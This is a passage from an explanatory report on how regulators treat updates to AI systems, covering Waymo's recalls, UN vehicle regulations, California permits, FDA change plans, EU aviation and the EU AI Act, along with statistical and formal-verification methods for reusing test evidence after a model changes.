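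The repair may have reduced the rate at which Waymo's cars entered closures without bringing it to zero, but there isn't enough public data to tell. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. But it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, its fleet was larger in the autumn, and it has not published the number of freeway miles or closures in either period. Counting cars may also exaggerate the number of independent failures, because the 13 spring entries happened on only three days.

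A convincing test would count the closures that Waymo's cars encounter. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters in which no car entered the closure to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Fifty test cars that each passed four closures a night would reach 3,000 encounters in 15 nights. Many of those would be at the same sites, so the test would have to last longer and cover several cities. If a specialist were ready to take over, the company could record what the software was about to do while exposing the workers to much less danger.

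Waymo first returned to freeways nine days after the first software installation in June. This interval alone doesn't prove that Waymo rushed, because it could have tested the software before installing it. But given what happened in the autumn, whatever tests it ran did not establish that the cars could handle closed lanes.

### Are the entries rare enough to accept?

Waymo's best defense is its crash record. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Waymo also said that the closed-lane events in the second recall caused no collisions or injuries. If the crash figures are right, taking Waymo's cars off all roads would probably lead to more injuries, because their passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But the DMV left the cars on city streets, where they do most of the driving behind those figures.

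A fleet-wide average is also a poor measure of safety on freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in late 2025. Suppose 10% of its miles are on freeways, and human drivers crash equally often per mile on freeways and streets. If Waymo's cars crashed 97% less often than human drivers on streets and 77% less often on freeways, the average reduction would be 95%. That average would not show that the cars crashed almost eight times as often per mile on freeways as on streets.

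The absence of collisions is reassuring but weak evidence of safety. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in nearly one entry in four. The true share is probably much lower. But at the autumn's pace the fleet would enter closed lanes about 100 times a year, so if its vehicles hit a worker in only 1 entry in 100, they would hit about one worker a year. At that rate, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such accident in the first 11 entries.

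Human drivers also enter construction zones, so the fairest comparison would be how often they and Waymo's cars do so per closure passed. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has provided that comparison. If it showed that human drivers do so more often, Waymo's case would be much stronger.

The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries. It based its decision on these repeated entries rather than on an average, and they were a good reason to act before anyone was hurt. The workers did not choose to ride in the cars, and they have little protection if one comes through the cones at freeway speed. After the failed repair, the DMV also had less reason to accept Waymo's word that the next one would work.

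The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, but it has not said how reliable they must be or given a timetable. The standard could be handling 99 closures in 100 correctly, or 9,999 in 10,000, which would take about a hundred times as much testing. If the DMV names a figure and publishes the results, outsiders will be able to judge the next repair before the cars return to the freeways.

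## Which changes to a system require a new approval

Federal law did not require Waymo to get approval before it replaced the driving software of its whole driverless fleet in June 2026. But Waymo would have needed the DMV's consent to add one more suburb to its California service area. A company that retrains a medical imaging model may need permission even if hospitals keep using it in exactly the same way.

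The rules differ in which changes count, who decides whether a change counts, what evidence the developer must provide, and what it can release without approval. California's rules apply mainly to changes in the certificate's domain D, and the rules on software updates apply to changes in its version v. None of these vehicle rules sets a numerical failure bound p, so someone has to judge whether a change has made the system too risky.

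### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 dates from 2020 and covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning the procedures by which the company checks, records and installs updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then handles each update itself, in roughly these steps:

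1. Identify the vehicles that will receive the update and check that it is compatible with their hardware and other software.
2. Assess whether it affects any system that an authority has approved.
3. Assess whether it adds, alters or switches on functions that were absent or inactive at approval.
4. Assess whether it affects anything else that the car needs for safe driving.
5. If it affects an approval, apply to the authority before releasing it.
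6. Record the assessment, inform the owner, and install the update in a way that leaves the car safe if the installation fails.

The manufacturer of a car that keeps its lane on motorways under Regulation 157 can take a new radio menu through these steps without involving the authority. An update that raises the lane-keeping system's top speed from 60 to 130 km/h changes an approved function, so the manufacturer has to apply to the authority. The authority records a *revision* if the documents have changed but the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm. It issues an *extension* if it needs further tests or has to alter the approval form itself. It grants a new approval if the car has become a different type.

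An identification number links the car to its approved software. The manufacturer assigns one number to all the software that matters for approval under a given regulation, and changes it whenever an update leads to an extension or a new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up what the authority approved. A newer version of Regulation 156 makes the number mandatory for updates after a car's registration, according to a paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. According to the same paper, a manufacturer may apply for a new approval for cars no longer in production so that their software can differ from that in new cars, and authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible.

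These steps work well for conventional software, where engineers can usually say which function a change affects. They are harder to apply to a learned model. A retrained pedestrian detector performs the same function as before, but it may miss pedestrians that the old version detected. The manufacturer has to use its own test results to decide whether the difference is large enough to affect the approval.

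Some newer systems use a single network for the entire driving task, from camera image to steering. In October 2026 Japan proposed that UN experts examine whether such "end-to-end" systems need their own requirements, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan's concerns include the difficulty of reproducing the network's behaviour and of tracing the cause of an accident. End-to-end systems also undermine the steps above, because any retraining of the network could affect every approved function. The manufacturer must therefore either apply for approval of every update or find another way to decide which ones need it.

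### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of automated driving rules that have the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation received twelve votes in favour, including those of the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, and three countries abstained.

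Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date about one month after the vote. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, gave an expected date of late 2026 or early 2027. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official of the responsible UN working party gave the date as January 2027.

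The legal notice supports what the official said. On July 30, 2026, the UN (2026) notified the agreement's members of the regulation, which it still called a draft. Unless more than one-fifth of the members object, the draft counts as adopted after six months and enters into force the same day, which would be about January 30, 2027. Until then, no authority can approve a car under it.

The rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than older vehicle regulations do. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer's main duties are these:

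- **Domain.** It must describe the operational design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January draft, lists geography, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, light and other road users.
- **Safety management.** It must run an audited system for finding and controlling risks, from development through to years of use.
- **Safety case.** It must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence that combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.
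- **Monitoring in service.** It must watch how the cars perform, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

Each car must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. According to Gardner (2026), a British lawyer, the standard requires cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the January draft set no numerical performance requirement.

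Regulations under the 1958 agreement handle changes after approval in the same way, through a revision, an extension or a new approval. Regulation 171 on driver assistance (UN, 2024), for example, published two years before Regulation 185, has chapters on software identification and modified vehicles. Regulation 185 adds a safety case against which to judge a change. If an update alters how the car recognizes cones, every claim that rests on tests of the old recognition software needs fresh support, and an authority can ask to see it. Under Regulation 156 alone, the authority might learn only that the manufacturer considered the update minor.

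The authority that granted the approval mainly decides whether a change requires a new one. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft also applied to authorities in countries that accept a car approved elsewhere. The British representative answered that the powers applied only to the granting authority. A country that sees new failures on its own roads may therefore have to persuade a foreign authority that an update caused them.

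Much of the detail is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April 2026 SAE proposed stating explicitly that an assessor may name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them. That would be useful after an update, because those tests are likely to concentrate on what the manufacturer meant to change. The official guidance on interpreting the rules is not due to be considered for adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so authorities may have to judge the first applications without it.

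In a paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into. A supplier that sells one system to five carmakers could then have an update assessed once instead of five times. But the paper also warns that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

None of this automatically binds Waymo in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to begin their own process for adopting a global regulation or explain in writing why they can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead and is taking comments until the end of July 2027.

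### California's permits

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. Each permit covers a stated operating domain. Expanding that domain requires an amended permit, but a new software release within the approved domain generally does not, even if it replaces most of the driving model.

The state revised these rules in 2026. A light vehicle now needs 50,000 test miles in its intended domain before it can move from one stage to the next. If each mile were an independent trial, 50,000 miles without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure per 17,000 miles or so. Human drivers in the United States have a police-reported crash roughly once every half a million miles, so meeting the requirement proves little about safety by itself. The revision also lets the DMV restrict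 part of a permit, as it did with Waymo's freeways, without suspending the whole permit.

An advantage of California's approach is that outsiders can see whether a robotaxi is driving in an unapproved suburb, whereas only the company can see that its planner has new weights. However, the rules focus most on expansion, and many of the failures described earlier happened on roads that the permit already covered.

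### Change plans for medical devices

Under American rules for medical devices, whether a change requires a new clearance depends on its effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices for the market as substantially equivalent to an existing device. After that, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any major change to the intended use, or any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer itself decides whether a change meets this test and records its reasons, which FDA inspectors can examine later.

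Under this rule alone, a company that retrains its model every few months must either go to the FDA each time, for a review with a target of 90 days of agency time, or conclude that the retraining is insignificant. In 2022 Congress added another option, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes and the tests they must pass in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release those changes without a new application.

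FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The table applies them to an imaginary model that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The FDA has cleared the model for scanners from two manufacturers, and its developer expects hospitals to start buying scanners from a third.

| Part of the plan | What it must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company intends to make | Retrain the model so that it also works on scans from the third make. Patients, purpose and type of image stay the same |
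| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release | Use scans from at least five hospitals and keep the test patients separate. Release only if the new version meets fixed limits on the new and the old scanners |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks | More hospitals can use the model, but retraining may make it worse on the old scanners |

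Suppose the protocol sets two limits on sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that the model finds. On the new scanner, the company must show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90%. On the old scanners, it must show with 95% confidence that sensitivity has fallen by less than 2 percentage points. (A real protocol would also limit false alarms.)

The company retrains the model and tests it on 400 scans from the new scanner that show bleeding. The new version flags 376 of them, or 94%, with a lower bound of about 92%. On 1,000 scans from the old scanners that show bleeding, the cleared version flagged 950. The new version misses 22 of those but flags 15 that the cleared version missed, for a total of 943. Sensitivity has fallen by 0.7 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 1.7. Both results are within the limits, so the company can release the update and revise the labelling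 without asking the FDA.

A hospital that owns only old scanners gains nothing from this update, though, and its model now misses seven more bleeds in every thousand. The impact assessment should have dealt with that case. The company could let such hospitals keep the old version, but it would then have to maintain and monitor two versions.

The plan also covers only certain kinds of change. The company could not use it to move from CT to MRI or to start looking for tumours, because the FDA has authorized neither change. The company cannot release a retrained model that fails the plan's tests, and it generally has to go back to the FDA to relax those tests, because they are part of what the agency authorized.

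Such plans are still uncommon. By most counts, roughly one in ten of the AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 had one, and the share among all AI devices in use is smaller because most older devices predate these plans. A company can write a plan only if it knows early what it will want to change and how it will test the result, and many young companies probably don't.

### Aircraft with frozen models

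European aviation rules sort design changes into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and a design company with the right approval can classify and approve it under its own procedures. A major change generally needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They build on earlier guidance for models that learn before approval and then stay fixed. The proposal offers no route to approval for a model that keeps adjusting its weights in flight. A 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation.

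An aircraft maker can still learn from experience under this approach. EASA's guidance calls for operators to record data in service so that the maker can check whether its safety assessment still holds. The maker can add the data to its training set, retrain the model on the ground and submit the result as a design change. For the runway detector described earlier, that would mean one new fixed version for the whole fleet, with new tests and new monitor boxes.

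This is slow, but it keeps the certificate's meaning clear, because v always refers to one known set of weights. If each aircraft learned separately, a fleet of 500 would soon contain 500 versions, and test flights by one would provide little evidence about the others. Waiting also does less harm in aviation than in some other fields, since a crew can usually land without the new function.

### "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act

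The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to carry out a conformity assessment before placing them on the market. They must repeat it after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

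A provider might sell a program that ranks job applicants and retrain it every quarter on recent applications. If the first assessment described the retraining and its limits, the new versions do not count as substantial modifications. The Act explicitly exempts such changes in systems that keep learning after sale, provided the technical documentation sets them out in advance. If the provider instead adds video interviews and the program starts scoring facial expressions, the change is unplanned and probably affects compliance. It may also violate the Act's separate ban on emotion recognition at work. If a customer uses the program to choose which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

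The exemption resembles an FDA plan but differs in who reviews it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It therefore writes and approves the list of foreseen changes, and later decides whether a change is on it. Market surveillance authorities can challenge the result afterwards. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products with built-in AI.

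Read literally, the definition would also exempt a planned change from a new assessment even if the change turns out badly, because only unforeseen changes can be substantial. But the provider must still meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management, so a planned update that breaks them is a violation.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys from August 2, 2028. Cars and aircraft are largely outside this part of the Act because the EU intends to add the Act's requirements to the separate laws for those sectors. General-purpose models have their own rules.

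Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are generally subject to them only after a significant design change. The provider of an old hiring program therefore has a reason to leave it unchanged or to keep every change small.

### Twelve small updates

Small changes are a problem for every one of these rules. Suppose a certificate allows fewer than 3 failures per million miles and the approved version of the software has 2.2. Each monthly update fixes some annoyance and, without anyone noticing, raises the failure rate by 3%. After ten updates the rate is 2.96, and the eleventh takes it to 3.05, above the limit.

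No realistic test would catch any single step. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 3% rise at the usual 5% level, the company would need about 14,000 failures under each of the two versions, or more than 6 billion miles of driving per version. The total rise of 43% is much easier to detect. It takes about 100 failures under each version, or some 45 million miles with the approved software and 31 million with the latest. The company therefore has to keep comparing the latest version with the approved one. (It also has to allow for changes in weather and routes between the two periods.)

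Regulation 156 requires each update to be assessed separately. The manufacturer records every update, so an auditor could reconstruct the series, but each one can truthfully be assessed as making no noticeable difference. In California, none of the twelve updates would trigger an amendment, because the domain stays the same. Small changes to the domain itself do need approval there, so a company that adds one street at a time needs permission for each. Under Regulation 185, in-service reports might eventually reveal the higher rate, but without a numerical limit the authority would have to argue about whether 3.14 is unreasonable.

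The FDA deals with this problem best. Its guidance on software changes tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared, not last month's release. In the imaging example, suppose a second retraining lowers sensitivity on the old scanners by another 0.7 points. The new version passes again when compared with its predecessor, but it fails when compared with the cleared version, because the total fall is 1.4 points with an upper bound of at least 2.4. The law also prevents versions released under a plan from becoming the baseline for later clearances, which rules out a slow drift from one device to the next. But changes made under the plan are protected from drift only if the protocol names the cleared version as the reference for its tests.

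European aviation rules have a similar safeguard for larger changes. A maker applying for a major change must consider relevant earlier changes together with the new one when deciding whether newer safety standards apply.

The AI Act is less clear about whether small updates can add up to a substantial modification. It measures compliance against the system that the provider first assessed, so the updates should count together. But it defines a substantial modification as "a change", so a provider could argue that each update is a separate change and that none is substantial. The sensible reading is to treat the difference between the assessed version and the current one as a single change. The Commission could settle the point in the guidelines that the Act requires it to write.

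A regulator could also limit the total rise in the failure rate since approval. The approved system in the driving example has a margin of 0.8 failures per million miles. The company could release updates without a new approval as long as it showed periodically that the total rise was below 0.4 failures per million miles. Once it could no longer show this, it would have to apply for a new approval. This is harder for rare harms such as deaths, where even the total rise may take years to measure.

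### Should regulators approve changes in advance?

The main argument for advance approval is that it speeds up repairs. If a defect causes one incident every four and a half days, as Waymo's closed-lane defect did in the autumn of 2026, 20 more would occur during a 90-day review. Slow reviews also encourage companies to release changes in batches, which makes it harder to find the change that caused a new fault.

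This argument is weaker when the company can avoid the danger in the meantime. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while someone examined the repair, which would make trips slower. A hospital that switches off a faulty model gives up more, especially if its doctors have lost some of their skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested can happen.

Advance approval also makes the company commit to a test before it knows the result. A team that has spent six months on a new model will be tempted to find reasons why a slightly disappointing score is good enough. If the pass mark is already in an authorized plan, an inspector can later compare what the team promised with what it did.

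The obvious objection is that the company judges its own changes and earns money by releasing them. It can also pass a test without improving the model. Suppose a model that is just bad enough to be unacceptable has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team trains 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Models tested on the same scans tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure. But the team can also learn from each failure how to score better on the test, which raises it. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts on one test set and require the company to report all of them. Better still, an outside body could hold the test set and return only a pass or a fail.

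Another objection is that a test written in advance covers only the failures people expected, which may be what went wrong with Waymo's June repair. Head scans vary much less than freeway conditions, and doctors can find out later whether the patient was bleeding. Plans therefore suit the imaging model better than they suit changes to a car's whole driving network.

Few systems require a regulator to examine every change, though critics of self-judgement sometimes compare advance approval with one that does. Under the ordinary FDA rule, Regulation 156 and the AI Act, the developer already decides whether a change is important enough to report, usually without a pass mark that anyone else has seen. A good plan approved in advance restricts the developer more, because it specifies the change, the data and the limit, and the regulator has read all three.

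In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for carmakers (also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). It would regulate how a company handles data, development, testing and changes to its models, and model updates would not need a new approval. Audits of these processes can identify a careless company, but they can't show that a particular update is safe, because a careful company can follow all its procedures and still release a worse model. The Dutch proposal is useful as an addition to named changes with fixed pass marks, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

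Approving changes in advance is most defensible when the changes are narrow and the company can measure their results soon after release, by comparing the new version with the originally approved one on data the development team has never seen. Changes that only shrink the operating domain can usually go ahead at once. A wider domain, a new purpose or a new kind of sensor should require a new approval from the regulator.

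| Rules | Which changes count | Who decides whether a change counts | Evidence due | What the developer can release without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Those that affect an approved system or function | The manufacturer, under an audited process | A recorded assessment, and tests if the authority wants them | Updates that it judges not to affect any approval |
| UN Regulation 185 (from about January 30, 2027) | Those that alter the approved type | The manufacturer first, then the authority that granted the approval | An up-to-date safety case and reports from service | Updates that leave the approval unaffected |
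| California permits | Mainly a larger domain | The DMV | An amended application | Most software releases inside the domain, and a smaller domain |
| FDA, without a plan | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of use | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | A new application, or a record of why none was needed | Changes that it judges insignificant |
| FDA, with a plan | Anything outside the plan that meets the ordinary test | The FDA in advance, then the manufacturer | The results of the tests in the protocol | Listed changes that pass |
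| EU aviation | Major design changes, including significant retraining | An approved design company or EASA | Proof that the changed design meets the requirements | Minor changes, if the company has the right approval |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Unforeseen changes that affect compliance or purpose | Usually the provider | A new conformity assessment | Changes set out in the first assessment |

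## How much old test evidence survives a model update

Suppose a model fails on 1% of its inputs both before and after an update. The update may have changed nothing important, or it may have fixed 0.4% of all inputs and broken a different 0.4%. Suppose all the newly broken inputs fall in a condition that makes up 1% of use, such as roadworks on rainy nights, and none of the newly fixed ones do. The failure rate in that condition then rises by 40 percentage points, while the overall rate stays at 1%.

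A table that compares the two versions input by input makes the change visible:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 98.6% | 0.4% (negative flips) |
| Old version wrong | 0.4% (positive flips) | 0.6% |

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version does not. Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides the flips by all inputs, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the inputs that the old version got right. The two rates are nearly equal when the old version is right on almost all inputs. But if it is right on 60% of inputs and the update breaks 6% of all inputs, the first rate is 6% and the second is 10%, so a test plan that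 limits negative flips has to state which rate it uses.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that negative flips occur because ordinary training lowers the average error without constraining the result for any particular input. It also describes a loss of robustness that an ordinary accuracy test would miss, where the new version still classifies an input correctly but no longer withstands small malicious changes to it. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories.

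*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) found that fine-tuning a new model from the old one's weights does not prevent negative flips, where the new model gets an input wrong that the old one got right. In one of its experiments, the flip rate was higher on the training images than on the validation images, so a developer can't assume that an input is safe because the new model trained on it.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

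Testing both versions on the same inputs is the most efficient way to find flips, which are inputs that only one version gets right. Suppose an update breaks 0.4% of inputs and fixes 0.1%, raising the failure rate from 1% to 1.3%. If each version gets its own random inputs, testers need about 15,600 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level. With shared inputs, they need about 3,400, because inputs that both versions get right or both get wrong cancel out.

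Paired tests also need fewer labels. When two classifiers give the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong, so nobody needs to check that input to find flips. In the first example, a million unlabelled images would contain about 8,000 flips, plus at most 6,000 images that both versions get wrong in different ways. People would have to check at most 14,000 images to find that the 4,000 negative flips all came from roadworks on rainy nights.

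It is harder to turn this comparison into a new certificate. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of negative flips. If n paired inputs contain no negative flip, that share is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Suppose the old tests support a bound of 1 in 2,000 and the new version has to meet 1 in 1,000. The developer can then allow negative flips on at most 1 in 2,000 inputs, which takes 6,000 paired inputs to show. Testing the new version from scratch would take only 3,000. (The chances of error also add up, so two 95% bounds together give only 90% confidence.)

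When failures are rare, the old results can save a lot of labelling but don't reduce the number of runs. Testers also have no reliable way to avoid running the new version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available while a language model is answering help predict negative flips, and found none that works in every case.

### The school-bus release

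Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the fault behind its December 2025 school-bus recall appeared only with the driverless software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The cars already had features that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the existing features made the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

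In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected driving systems between November 5 and 17, outside its normal release schedule. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

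The dates alone would be weak evidence that the release increased violations. It came out around the start of the school year, when cars meet far more school buses, so violations could have risen without any change in the software. Waymo's explanation is more convincing because it includes a mechanism, although outsiders can't check it. The explanation also accounts for only one behaviour. Claims Journal reported that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix, so either the fix was incomplete or the cars had other faults around school buses.

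### What a fresh start costs

If the old results don't carry over, the developer has to test the new version from scratch. The number of trials depends on the target and the statistical method. To show that the failure rate is below p at 99% confidence, the developer needs about ln(100)/p trials without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality is more general and applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the observed average over n trials by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), so a margin of t at 99% confidence takes ln(100)/(2t²) trials.

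| Target or margin | Trials without a failure | Trials under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 460 | About 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 4,600 | About 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | About 4.6 million | About 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in a billion | About 4.6 billion | About 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that processed 1,000 images a second would need 53 days for 4.6 billion images and about 73 million years for 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

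This is a serious problem for Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, who propose a certification scheme for AI systems based on aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A regulator first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of variations that the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the system with two existing statistical tools:

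1. RoMA makes many small random variations of one image. For each variation, it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
2. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the estimates, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average.

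Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples the one-in-a-billion target needs, but they do not give the number. By the formula above, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own set of variations. They concede that the inequality is conservative, so models that are safe enough may fail the test. At this target, no model could realistically be tested on enough images to pass. Even a perfect score on a billion images would give a bound no better than about 1 in 21,000.

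RoMA's bell curve does not solve the problem, because a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the mean and a thousand variations will seldom reach even four. The scheme checks whether the values follow a bell curve, but that check provides almost no evidence about the part of the curve where there are no data. In an earlier comparison with exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 1% is ten million times the target of one in a billion.

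Another gap is that gRoMA starts from images the model already classifies correctly, so it ignores the model's ordinary mistakes. The units also differ, because aviation's target is per hour and the tools estimate a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the paper's main example, an automatic emergency braking system, would need an even stricter limit per image unless it could tolerate isolated errors. Levy and Perl report no measurements for that example and leave a trial on a real system to future work.

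Their treatment of updates is simple and sound. After a material change, testers sample the new version from scratch against the same limits, without needing access to its weights. The regulator must publish the acceptable rate before anyone runs the test. This could work well with a limit of a few per cent, but it cannot support a claim of one in a billion.

### Reusing a mathematical proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove, without sampling, that a network meets a safety condition for every input in a given set, even if the set is infinite. This can take hours even for a small network, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the work after a change.

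In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) reuse the ranges that a verifier calculates during a proof. For each neuron in each layer, the verifier finds a range guaranteed to contain every value the neuron can take. If the ranges at the last layer lie within the safe limits, the proof is complete.

When the domain grows and the weights stay the same, rechecking the first two layers can be enough. If every input from the larger domain still produces values within the old ranges after those layers, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. In one example, two inputs may each vary from −1 to 1, and the old proof allows a neuron in the second layer to reach 12. The developer then raises the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1. A quick calculation puts the neuron's new maximum at 12.4, which is over the limit, but it combines the highest values of two earlier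 neurons, which can't occur at the same time. An exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still holds.

Another method uses a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most 100 times the change in the input, and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, then each new output differs from an old one by at most 2. If the old outputs ranged from 1 to 8, the new ones must lie between −1 and 10. If all outputs from −10 to 10 are safe, the larger domain is safe too.

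When fine-tuning changes the weights, the verifier can reuse the old ranges. It checks whether each new layer still maps every value in its old input range into the next layer's old range, and whether the last layer stays within the safe limits. These checks are independent, so many computers can run them at once. If one fails, the engineers can widen the range at that point and check whether the resulting values fit within a later layer's old range. In the worst case, they have to verify the whole network again.

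Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that uses a camera to follow a track. Rechecking an enlarged domain took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time, and rechecking fine-tuned weights took between 4.19% and 37.52%. The fine-tuning figures include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was higher. The proofs cover only the layers after the convolutions, which extract shapes from the image. The team froze the convolutions during fine-tuning and did not verify them. If the convolutions missed the edge of the track, the car could leave the track even though the proof was still valid.

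### Reusing the search or the samples

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses a verifier's search instead of its conclusions. Many verifiers split a hard problem into cases according to whether particular neurons are active, and keep splitting until they can settle every case. IVAN saves this tree of cases, removes splits that helped little, and starts from the rest when verifying the new version. It checks every remaining case again on the new weights, so the result is a complete new proof. The two versions must have the same architecture, and IVAN saves time only if their weights are similar.

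On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The updates in these tests rounded the weights to fewer digits, which changes a network much less than retraining usually does. When the team randomly changed the weights of five image networks by 2%, IVAN was still faster than starting from scratch on all five, but at 10% it was slower on four of them.

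If an update changes only the last layer, the researchers can prove how large a change the old tree will tolerate. The change is harmless to the reuse if its size is at most

|m| / (c × s),

where m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, c is the size of the weights in the safety condition, and s is the largest signal that can enter the last layer. With a margin of 0.5, a condition of size 1 and signals of up to 10, the limit is 0.05. A proof that only just succeeded therefore tolerates almost no change.

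A related method from the same group works on much larger networks because it relies on samples. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) run the updated classifier on the same noisy copies and calculate an upper bound ζ on how often it disagrees with the old one. As long as p − ζ is above one half, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ) can alter the new version's result. With σ = 1, p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the guaranteed distance falls only from 1.28 to 1.23.

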